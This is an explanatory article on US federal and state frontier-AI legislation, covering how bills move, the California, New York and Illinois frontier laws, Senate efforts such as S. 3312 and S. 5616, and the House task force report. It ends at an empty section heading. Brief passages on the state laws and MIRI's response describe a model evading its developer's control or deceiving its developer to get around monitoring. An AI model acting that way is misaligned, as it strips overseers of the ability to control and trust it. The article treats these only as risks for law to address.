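# Frontier AI Legislation in the US Congress: Basic Accountability Duties and Comprehensive Statutes

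## How Congress makes AI law, and the two approaches it has tried

Since 2023, members of the US Congress have proposed two kinds of law on artificial intelligence. One kind would give the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models a few duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. The other is a single broad statute that would cover those models and issues such as consumer harm, work, children, liability and research. As of December 6, 2026, Congress has enacted neither. Three states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws of the first kind, and much of the argument in Washington is about whether a federal law should override them.

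Congress has passed laws on narrower AI subjects, but rarely. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the law firm's selective list, showed one enacted law as of August 3, 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. Most of the other bills on the list had not moved past introduction.

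### The path of a bill

Members of Congress sometimes publish a discussion draft, which is legislative text released for comment, before introducing a bill. Once a member introduces a bill in the House of Representatives or the Senate, the chamber refers it to committee. The House can send a bill to several committees, while the Senate usually picks one. The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee handle many of the bills about AI companies' duties. The judiciary committees handle copyright and liability, and the labor committees handle employment. The committee's chair then decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on it, but most bills never get one.

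A bill that clears committee goes to the floor, where the whole chamber votes. The other chamber must then pass the same text, and the president signs or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill that passes one chamber may therefore still not become law. On Steptoe's August list, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, had passed the Senate in January 2026 but not yet the House. The KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety, had passed the House in June but not yet the Senate.

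The House can pass even a disputed bill by simple majority under its regular procedure. Most of the bills it passes are uncontroversial and take a faster route that requires two-thirds of those voting. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where debate on most bills can continue until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. This lets 41 senators block a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster, which no longer requires them to keep speaking. No party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so an ordinary AI bill needs votes from both parties.

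Congress can bypass an ordinary floor vote in two ways. The first is budget reconciliation, a special procedure for bills on taxes and spending, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. But under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its real purpose, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. Supporters of a ten-year pause on state AI laws tried reconciliation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the pause, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

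The second way is to attach the text to a bill that Congress feels it must pass, especially the defense authorization act, which it has passed every year for more than six decades. The defense act still needs 60 votes in the Senate, but the AI text does not need its own floor time, and a senator who dislikes it has to decide whether to oppose the whole defense bill over it. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research, became law this way.

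Each Congress lasts two years. Bills that have not become law by then expire, and their sponsors have to start again with a new bill, a new committee referral and possibly a new committee chair. The deadline for bills introduced in 2025 and 2026 is January 3, 2027.

| Congress | Term | House | Senate | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118th | January 2023 to January 2025 | Republican | Democratic | Joe Biden (Democrat) |
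| 119th | January 2025 to January 2027 | Republican | Republican | Donald Trump (Republican), from January 20, 2025 |
| 120th | January 2027 to January 2029 | Democratic | Democratic | Donald Trump (Republican) |

Of the three Congresses, only the 119th has one party in control of both chambers and the White House, and even there the Senate filibuster lets the minority block most bills. From January 2027, an AI bill will need the support of a Democratic House and some Republican senators, plus either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

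### Narrow bills and comprehensive statutes

The two approaches give different answers to three questions: which systems does the law cover, what must be done, and who enforces it?

A narrow accountability bill covers only the most capable general-purpose models, and often only those of large companies. It imposes a few duties, mostly about transparency. The developer must publish a plan for managing the worst risks and report serious incidents to the government. Some bills also require an outside audit. One agency or an attorney general usually enforces the bill and can seek fines. Such a bill does not regulate what a chatbot may discuss with a child or how an employer may use AI in hiring.

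A comprehensive AI statute covers many kinds of system, from the largest models to ordinary hiring software. It draws its duties and enforcers from several bodies of law. The enforcers can include the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft from 2026, sets rules for the largest models, for example. The Future of Privacy Forum found that it also has provisions on AI literacy, cybersecurity, international standards, notice of layoffs caused by AI, and a study of government pressure on AI companies over content.

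The two categories overlap. The part of that draft on the largest models closely follows the state laws, so a comprehensive statute can contain nearly all of a narrow bill. The narrow part then becomes law only if the rest of the statute does too. Single-subject bills, such as those on children's chatbots or deepfakes, fit neither category.

The term "high-risk" causes some confusion because people use it for two different things. A high-risk model is dangerous because of what it can do, whoever uses it. The usual example is a model that could give expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon. A high-risk use is one where the decision matters a great deal to the person it affects, though the software behind it may be quite simple. For example, a program that ranks job applicants can unfairly keep thousands of people out of work.

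Colorado's 2024 law, SB24-205, regulated uses of AI. According to the Justice Department, which joined a lawsuit against the law by the AI company xAI, it set duties of disclosure, reporting and prevention for products in areas like mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Comprehensive statutes often try to cover high-risk uses as well as the high-risk models that narrow accountability bills address.

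Most of the bills identify high-risk models by training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, and a general-purpose model above it is a frontier model. Reaching that threshold would take about 116 days for 10,000 chips running at full speed, if each performed 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023. California's definition, in the legal code as CounselStack reproduces it, also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

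This measure is attractive because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree first on how to test whether a model is dangerous. But it is only a proxy. Training methods improve, so a later model may reach the same abilities with fewer operations and fall below the threshold. The count also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers questions, which can significantly affect what it can do.

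### Preemption: floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Congress can also displace state laws on a whole subject, which is called preemption. A federal AI law could use preemption in two different ways.

Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York gave them 72 hours. New York could keep its shorter deadline if the federal law were a floor, which allows stricter state rules, but not if it were a ceiling, which forbids them. Congress could also impose a moratorium, which forbids state rules without putting any federal rule in their place and so leaves the subject with no AI-specific regulation.

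The scope of the clause matters as much as its type. A ban on state laws about "AI" would cover rules on hiring and chatbots. A ban on state laws about the development of AI models would mostly apply to the three frontier laws, although it might also cover a chatbot law that forces a company to retrain its model.

A president can't override state AI laws by executive order. The Justice Department has set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, but Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that creating the task force does not alone displace any state law or change what companies have to do. The Commerce Department first has to identify a law and refer it, and then the government has to win in court. An act of Congress would be much quicker and more certain, so the companies and officials who want a single national rule keep returning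 to Congress.

### What the three state laws require

California acted first. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill, and asked a group of experts to work out a policy. Its successor, SB 53, was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. The California Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as filling a gap left by the federal government. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and the state's emergency services office, Cal OES, runs a portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page for the reports the law requires.

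On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that finalized New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed on July 6, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

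The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, and the heavier duties fall only on these companies. All three laws aim at catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only three routes to that harm count:

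- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it handles these risks. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the protection of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The company chooses its own thresholds, but it must follow its framework, and New York can fine it if it doesn't. This is fairly modest regulation, because a company that follows a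 weak plan is in a better legal position than one that breaks an ambitious plan.

Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. They also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers.

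Finally, all three states require developers to report critical safety incidents, but they define the term narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report the theft of even its most dangerous model if nobody had been hurt yet. A catastrophe also counts. The only incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and even then the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

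The laws differ more in their deadlines and checks:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ownership and contact details filed with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
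| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

A summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) gives the California deadline and fine, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the staggered Illinois dates. All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each state's attorney general sues for these fines, and private individuals can't sue under the New York and Illinois laws.

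New York is already preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that registration for large developers had opened. The state's new AI office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the law's requirements could expand without another legislative vote.

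The Illinois audit is the biggest addition. Under the state Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit checks whether the company complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. California's SB 813 instead sets up a voluntary scheme in which private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs) assess AI systems under state requirements, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

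Law firms differ on whether these laws add up to the confusing patchwork that supporters of preemption complain about. Levi and colleagues wrote that Illinois was adding to an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine called the three frontier laws "substantially harmonized" and saw in them a de facto national standard, since the big developers operate in all three states. The second description seems closer to the truth for frontier models, because a company that meets the shortest deadline and pays for the Illinois audit has done most of what the other two states require. The patchwork complaint is stronger for AI law as a whole, where states have written quite different rules on hiring, chatbots and much else.

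New York and Illinois have also planned for a federal law that doesn't preempt theirs. New York's office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of its own. Under the Illinois text, compliance with an equivalent federal law can substitute for compliance with the whole act, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.

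## The Senate's first attempts in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 senators began two efforts to pass an AI law. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then majority leader, wanted a comprehensive statute and started by gathering advice. John Thune, then the Senate's second-ranking Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wrote a shorter bill that would make companies report on certain uses of AI. Neither effort produced a law. In 2024 a third group, led by the Utah Republican Mitt Romney, turned to the danger that the most powerful models could help someone build a weapon.

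### Schumer's forums and the roadmap

Schumer announced his plan on June 21, 2023, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Senate Democrats' text of the prepared speech, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, lists five principles, with innovation first. Security meant protecting jobs as well as the country, and accountability covered harms such as biased hiring and the unpaid use of artists' work. Foundations meant democratic institutions, especially elections. Explainability meant that users should be able to find out why a system gave a particular answer.

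The speech proposed few rules. The closest it came to one was saying that companies should have to explain their systems' answers in simple terms, which Schumer admitted even experts often couldn't do. He promised to work toward "comprehensive legislation" but warned that a law might not address every issue.

Schumer also argued that hearings were too slow, and that AI would have changed by the time Congress acted through them. In a hearing, senators make opening statements and then question witnesses for five minutes each, often on unrelated points. He proposed "AI Insight Forums", where developers, scholars, unions and advocates would sit around a table with senators and argue. The Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich hosted the forums with him. Axios (2023) noted that committee chairs would still have to propose the bills.

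The hosts held nine forums between September 13 and December 6, 2023. More than 60 senators attended the first, along with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella, according to Akin's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). Fortune (2023) listed the subjects of the other eight as innovation, the workforce, "high impact" uses such as health and finance, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, "doomsday scenarios", and national security.

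Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, counted 127 participants in the first seven forums, 13 of them from labor unions. The last two forums had 17 and 21 participants. Senators' interest seems to have faded. Apart from the hosts, only two senators attended any part of the eighth forum, on doomsday scenarios. Schumer opened it by giving each participant 30 seconds to state the probability that AI would end in catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly the people with money at stake.

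The forums were closed to the public and the press. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, objected that the companies Congress meant to regulate were advising senators in private. The guest lists partly supported this objection. Miller found that most of the 21 participants at the national security forum came from the technology and defense industries, and that the participants included two civil liberties groups and one union.

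Schumer wanted a round table because of his complaint about five-minute questions. He gave a different reason for holding it in private, arguing that people would speak more frankly. That is reasonable, and he also said that committees would go on holding ordinary hearings. Some participants published written statements or gave interviews afterward, but nobody outside the room could check which advice the senators had taken, or from whom.

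The four hosts published their conclusions on May 15, 2024. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, described a 31-page report that drew on the forums and on several private briefings, one of them classified. Most of it consisted of requests to Senate committees:

- to consider transparency and testing requirements for high-risk uses, with finance and housing as likely places to start (Davis Wright Tremaine's *All-In on AI* (2024))
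- to pass a comprehensive privacy law covering data security, consent and data brokers (Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024))
- to protect children online, write a testing framework for self-driving vehicles and consider a ban on using AI for social scoring (The Washington Times (2024))

The senators were much more specific about money, calling for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense. They took this target from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had set up in 2018. In its roadmap, which could not itself appropriate money, the Senate AI Working Group asked the Appropriations Committee to draft emergency spending to close the gap between the target and current budgets. Agencies such as the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation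 and the National Institutes of Health would share the money, according to Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024).

After almost a year of work, Schumer's group had no bill. One reason was that no single committee is responsible for AI, as Orrick's *Senators release roadmap for federal AI policy* (2024) pointed out, so a bill written by four senators would have taken work away from several chairs. Schumer had left the bills to the committee chairs from the start, and after the last forum Rounds told reporters that it was time for the committees to step in, according to Miller. The hosts had also limited themselves to points on which both parties agreed, and it is easier to agree that high-risk uses need "appropriate" transparency than to decide who enforces it and what the fine is.

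*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected mostly critical reactions to the Senate report, though IBM's chief executive praised it. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, feared that leaving the work to committees would delay legislation until it was too late to be effective. The fear was justified for that Congress, at least, because the committees had less than eight months left, with an election in the middle, and Congress did not pass the privacy law.

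### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

Thune and Klobuchar did not wait for the forums to finish. On November 15, 2023, two weeks before the seventh, they introduced S. 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*. Four Republicans and four Democrats sponsored it. Like a narrow accountability bill, it relied on a few duties of disclosure and assessment, but it attached them to uses of AI instead of to models. It also told online platforms to notify users about AI-generated content, and it funded no large program. The Commerce Committee replaced the whole text in 2024, and the new version sorts AI systems into two tiers by the decisions they make:

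| | High-impact system | Critical-impact system |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | A person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, government services or insurance | Collecting or analyzing biometric data without consent; directly managing critical infrastructure; criminal justice |
| Role of the AI | Makes the decision or substantially replaces human judgment | The same, or merely "facilitates" human judgment |
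| Further condition | Poses a significant risk to safety, or violates constitutional or federal rights | Poses a significant risk to safety, or violates constitutional rights |
| Main duties | Transparency report before deployment and every year | Risk assessment before deployment and at least every two years; certification against federal standards |

Both tiers leave out systems that only the Defense Department or an intelligence agency uses. The main duties fall on the deployer, the company that operates a system for itself or its customers. A business that buys a finished product and doesn't substantially modify it is an "end user" and has no reporting duty if the deployer has reported.

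The transparency report for a high-impact system describes the system's purpose, its expected costs and benefits, and how the company measures and monitors its risks. The company submits the report to the Commerce Department, and the bill does not require anyone to publish it. The company can leave out trade secrets and confidential business information. A company that already manages risk under another federal agency's rules, as banks do, counts as complying.

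A company with a critical-impact system has to assess the system's risks at least 30 days before deployment, and then has 90 days to report to the department. The department might receive the report as late as 60 days after deployment. It can ask for more information, but it cannot keep a system off the market because of the report's contents.

The certification rules are stricter but would have taken effect later. The department would first appoint an advisory committee and write a three-year plan. After public comment, it would then issue standards for testing critical-impact systems. Companies would have at least 180 days to prepare, unless the department found good cause for a different date. If the department took the full year that the bill allowed for the plan, the first standard would normally bind companies no sooner than about 18 months after enactment. Each company would then certify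 its own systems without an outside audit, but it could not certify a system if reasonable care would have shown that the certificate was false.

The department could investigate and impose a civil penalty of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product, whichever was greater. For an intentional violation, it could ban the company from deploying the system, a heavier sanction than any fine in the three later state laws. The attorney general could also sue if the department referred the case. The bill gave private individuals no right to sue and had no preemption clause, so states could have set stricter rules.

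To see how the tiers work, suppose a software company runs a program that scores job applications and automatically rejects the bottom half. Access to employment is on the high-impact list, and the program has replaced human judgment for everyone it rejects. The company is the deployer, and the employers who buy the service are end users. But if the program only ranks the applications and a recruiter still reads every one, the company could argue that the program does not "substantially replace" human judgment.

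The table's third row shows a bigger problem. A hiring program rarely threatens anyone's safety, so under the rewritten text it counts as high-impact only if it "violates" someone's rights, for example through racial discrimination. The company would have to admit to breaking the law before it had to provide the report. The original 2023 text required only a "significant risk" to constitutional rights or safety, which makes more sense for a duty that applies before deployment. The committee probably weakened the bill in this respect by accident.

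Suppose a private utility uses AI to decide when to open and close circuit breakers on its transmission lines, which the Department of Homeland Security has designated as critical infrastructure. The AI would be a critical-impact system because it directly manages electrical infrastructure and a mistake could cut power to a hospital. It would count even if a human operator approved every step, because a system in this tier only has to "facilitate" a decision. The utility would have to carry out the risk assessment and, once standards existed, certify the system. A city-owned utility running the same software itself would have neither duty, because the bill applies them only to nongovernmental organizations.

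A general-purpose frontier model fits neither tier. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the senators introduced the bill, was not built or deployed to decide who gets a job or when a breaker opens. If another company put it inside the hiring program, that product could become a high-impact system, and OpenAI would have to give the deployer information such as the model's size, known risks and permitted uses. But if someone used GPT-4 through an ordinary chatbot to plan a biological attack, neither tier would apply. OpenAI also would not have to tell the government anything before releasing a more dangerous model, or after a thief had stolen its weights.

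The committee did improve the coverage of high-impact systems. The 2023 text covered systems "specifically developed" for decisions such as hiring, which might have excluded a product built on a general-purpose model. The committee changed this to "specifically deployed", so coverage depends on what the product is actually used for. It also dropped the phrase "critical-impact foundation model", which the 2023 text used once without defining it.

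S. 3312 got further than most AI bills. The committee voted to send it to the full Senate on July 31, 2024, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). But the committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, did not formally report it until December 18. The Senate placed it on the calendar that day and took no further action, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2023). The bill expired 16 days later without a floor vote. Thune became majority leader in January 2025, and he and Klobuchar returned to the subject in 2026.

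### Romney's group and the extreme risks of models

On April 16, 2024, a month before the roadmap came out, Romney, the Democrat Jack Reed, the Republican Jerry Moran and the independent Angus King sent Schumer's group a framework limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, the kind of danger that S. 3312 did not cover. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, called it the first in Congress to deal only with the extreme risks of advanced models. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed licensing powerful models in 2023, but as part of a wider plan.

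The full text, in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the senators took from an executive order by President Biden. The models must also be general-purpose or meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators said such models did not exist yet.

They wanted oversight to begin with the hardware, so companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would have to check who their customers were and report big purchases. A developer would have to notify the government before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four threats, and protect the model from theft. It would then need a license to release the model. The license might allow open release of a low-risk model but limit a riskier one to vetted customers. The senators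 left open who would issue the licenses, but suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or an interagency committee like the one that reviews foreign investments.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, welcomed the framework but thought it too narrow. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that a highly capable system could cause a catastrophe even when its users meant well, because developers might be unable to control it, a case that a law about misuse would not cover.

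On December 19, 2024, the four senators and the Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which was based on the framework. The bill kept the 10^26 threshold, added radiological threats and gave oversight to the Commerce Department, which would set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office with $50 million in authorized funding. It did not adopt the institute's suggestion, and it barred the office from requiring tests for any other kind of risk in its evaluation.

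The senators also dropped the license. Under the bill, the office would design an evaluation, and the developer would run it on its own model before release. The evaluation would compare people's ability to create a threat with the model to their ability to create the same threat without it. The comparison matters because a model that repeats what is already in a library adds less danger than one that supplies a missing step.

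The developer would send the results to the office, which could then start a review lasting up to 90 days. If the office found the safeguards insufficient, it could prohibit the release. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the secretary of commerce.

*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, called this a "presumption of approval". The phrase isn't in the bill, but it is a fair description, because the bill let a developer release a model unless the government objected, whereas the framework required the government to agree first. The bill is unclear about whether the developer had to wait out the 90 days, and it leaves the timing to later regulations. This is a serious gap, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are on the internet.

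The office could fine a company up to $1 million a day for breaking any of the rules, and anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill also required owners of data centers able to perform 10^20 operations per second to report the centers' locations. At full speed, such a center could reach the 10^26 threshold in about 12 days.

The bill would not normally have covered the hiring program or the grid controller, however much harm they did, because ordinary software falls far below its threshold. It would have covered a frontier model even before anyone had found a use for it. But the review applied only to models that a developer planned to make available to others. A company could have used a dangerous model internally without a review, although the bill's rules on cybersecurity and adversarial testing would still have applied.

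AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists no action on the bill after its introduction. That Congress ended 15 days after the bill was introduced, and Romney retired from the Senate the same day. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but its 10^26 threshold remained in use.

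## The House task force report of December 2024

The House started later than the Senate. In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, announced a Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. Each appointed twelve members from the committees that handle AI bills, according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), from the Office of Hakeem Jeffries. This gave the committees a larger role than they had in Schumer's group of four, although the task force still could not send a bill to the floor itself.

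Two Californians led the task force. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video game company. Ted Lieu, the Democratic co-chair, studied computer science and in January 2023 introduced a resolution on AI that ChatGPT had written. Darrell Issa, a Republican member, told Bloomberg Government (*AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress*) that Obernolte did not "push his conclusions" and encouraged colleagues to learn for themselves.

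The task force's members met more than 100 experts, according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024). On December 17, 2024, they published a report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. The chapters cover the government's own use of AI, preemption, privacy, national security, research and standards, civil rights, education and work, intellectual property, content authenticity, open and closed systems, energy, small business, agriculture, healthcare and financial services, but none is about frontier models.

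The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) called the task force's report similar to the Senate roadmap of May. The two cover many of the same subjects, but the House members set no spending target like the senators' $32 billion a year. They also explained more fully how they thought Congress should regulate AI.

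### Sector by sector, and in increments

The task force adopted seven principles, including promoting innovation, protecting people against AI's risks and harms, helping the government use AI, and keeping humans at the center of policy. It also advised lawmakers to check whether a problem is new before writing a law about it, since existing law may already apply. For example, a bank whose software refuses loans to people because of their race is already breaking the law.

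The other two principles matter most for the choice between a narrow bill and a comprehensive statute. One is that regulation should stay sectoral. Agencies that already oversee a field should use their existing powers to regulate AI in that field, because they understand the field and know its companies. The Food and Drug Administration would judge an AI system that reads X-rays, and bank regulators would supervise one that approves loans. Congress would give these agencies expertise and fill gaps in their powers, without creating a central AI regulator.

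This is a reasonable way to handle high-risk uses. A false negative on a cancer scan and an unfair loan refusal are different problems, and a single standard for both would probably be vague. A comprehensive statute could still follow the principle if each title amended the law of one sector. It could not easily do what Colorado had done seven months earlier and set one list of duties for every "high-risk" system.

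The principle works much less well for high-risk models, because a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one sector. The FDA can examine a medical product built on the model, but it has no reason to ask whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen, or whether the developer has protected the weights from theft. By the time a sectoral regulator has something to regulate, the developer has already trained the model and usually released it.

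The last principle is to legislate in increments. The task force thought AI was changing too quickly for Congress to settle the subject in one law, so it recommended targeted steps that Congress could revise as evidence came in. This is a more direct argument against a comprehensive statute than the sectoral principle is, because a large statute fixes many definitions at once, and if one proves wrong, Congress has to reopen a law that took years to negotiate.

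A narrow accountability bill fits the incremental principle quite well, since requiring a company to publish a safety plan is a small step that produces evidence for the next one. But the bill regulates a technology directly, so it fits the sectoral principle poorly. The task force did not discuss this tension, and its principles alone don't determine whether Congress should pass such a bill.

### What the task force recommended on the disputed questions

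The task force described the options for preemption but did not choose one. It found that Congress could use preemption for several purposes, that a federal law could set floors or ceilings for state rules, and that one law could preempt some state rules while leaving others in place. It also warned that definitions had to suit their purpose. The chapter's only recommendation was that Congress commission a study of the federal and state rules that already apply to AI.

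The task force was more definite about open models, whose weights anyone can download. It found that open models encourage innovation and competition and that there was limited evidence for restricting them, and it recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks. By contrast, the framework from Romney's group would have required developers to get a license before releasing the weights of a frontier model. Waiting for evidence carries a particular risk here, because an open release is permanent.

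The civil rights chapter contains the strongest language on high-risk uses. The members found that improper use of AI can break the law and deprive people of important rights. They recommended that humans take part in highly consequential decisions that use AI, to catch and correct its mistakes. They also wanted Congress to explore transparency for the people affected, support technical standards, and give sectoral regulators the tools to deal with discrimination.

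Under the task force's approach, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, perhaps with more technical staff, would apply existing discrimination law to a hiring program that automatically rejects the bottom half of applicants. The employer might someday have to tell applicants about the program. S. 3312, the Thune–Klobuchar bill, was at least an attempt to specify a report, a deadline and a fine. The task force left all three to later legislation.

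The members supported research on testing and evaluating AI. They also wanted to keep the American approach to standards, in which industry and other experts write voluntary standards with help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Obernolte had already sponsored the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have given NIST's testing center a basis in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill in September 2024, but it expired with that Congress. The center, now called CAISI, could not require companies to submit models for testing.

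The national security chapter is mostly about the military. The members recommended closer congressional oversight of AI in national security, more AI training at the Defense Department, continued oversight of autonomous weapons policy, and international cooperation on military AI. These recommendations mainly concern how the United States and its adversaries use AI. Romney's framework was entirely about the danger that a private company's model could help a terrorist make a weapon. The report lists that danger as something to evaluate further.

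None of the 89 recommendations would have required the developer of a frontier model to publish a safety plan, report an incident, hire an auditor or test a model before release. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) described the task force's purpose as detailing regulatory standards and the actions Congress needed to take, but the task force detailed neither for frontier developers.

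The omission mattered more after Trump revoked Biden's executive order, five weeks after the report came out. The order had required developers to tell the government about their frontier models, including the results of safety tests. If the task force had recommended putting that reporting duty into a statute, Congress would at least have had a bipartisan proposal for replacing it.

### Reactions

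Business groups were pleased with the task force report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) welcomed findings that matched its own call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach". The task force report gave less to companies that wanted relief from state laws, because Colorado's law was due to take effect in 2026 and a study would not delay it.

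*Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collected fifteen responses, starting with one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The committee had backed the AI Civil Rights Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2024, which would have banned discriminatory algorithms and required independent audits of algorithms used in important decisions, before and after deployment. The task force's civil rights chapter is weak compared with that bill. The task force members accepted that algorithms can discriminate, but a company that ignored all of their recommendations would have faced no new penalty.

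People worried about catastrophic risk could make a similar comparison within two days, when Romney's group introduced S. 5616. Its sponsors, like the task force, came from both parties, but they agreed on a mandatory evaluation and on giving the government power to block a release. Bipartisanship alone therefore doesn't explain the task force's silence on frontier models. But the task force had a harder job than five like-minded senators, because it had 24 members and covered subjects from farming to copyright.

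The co-chairs presented the report as a beginning. Lieu said it "provides a foundation" for both American leadership and appropriate guardrails, according to Insurance Journal. Obernolte called it "a giant to-do list for future Congresses, starting with the 119th". That is a fair response to the complaint that the report contained no bill, since the Congress that commissioned it had 17 days left. The complaint about frontier developers remains, because the list included no duties for them.

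### What became of the recommendations

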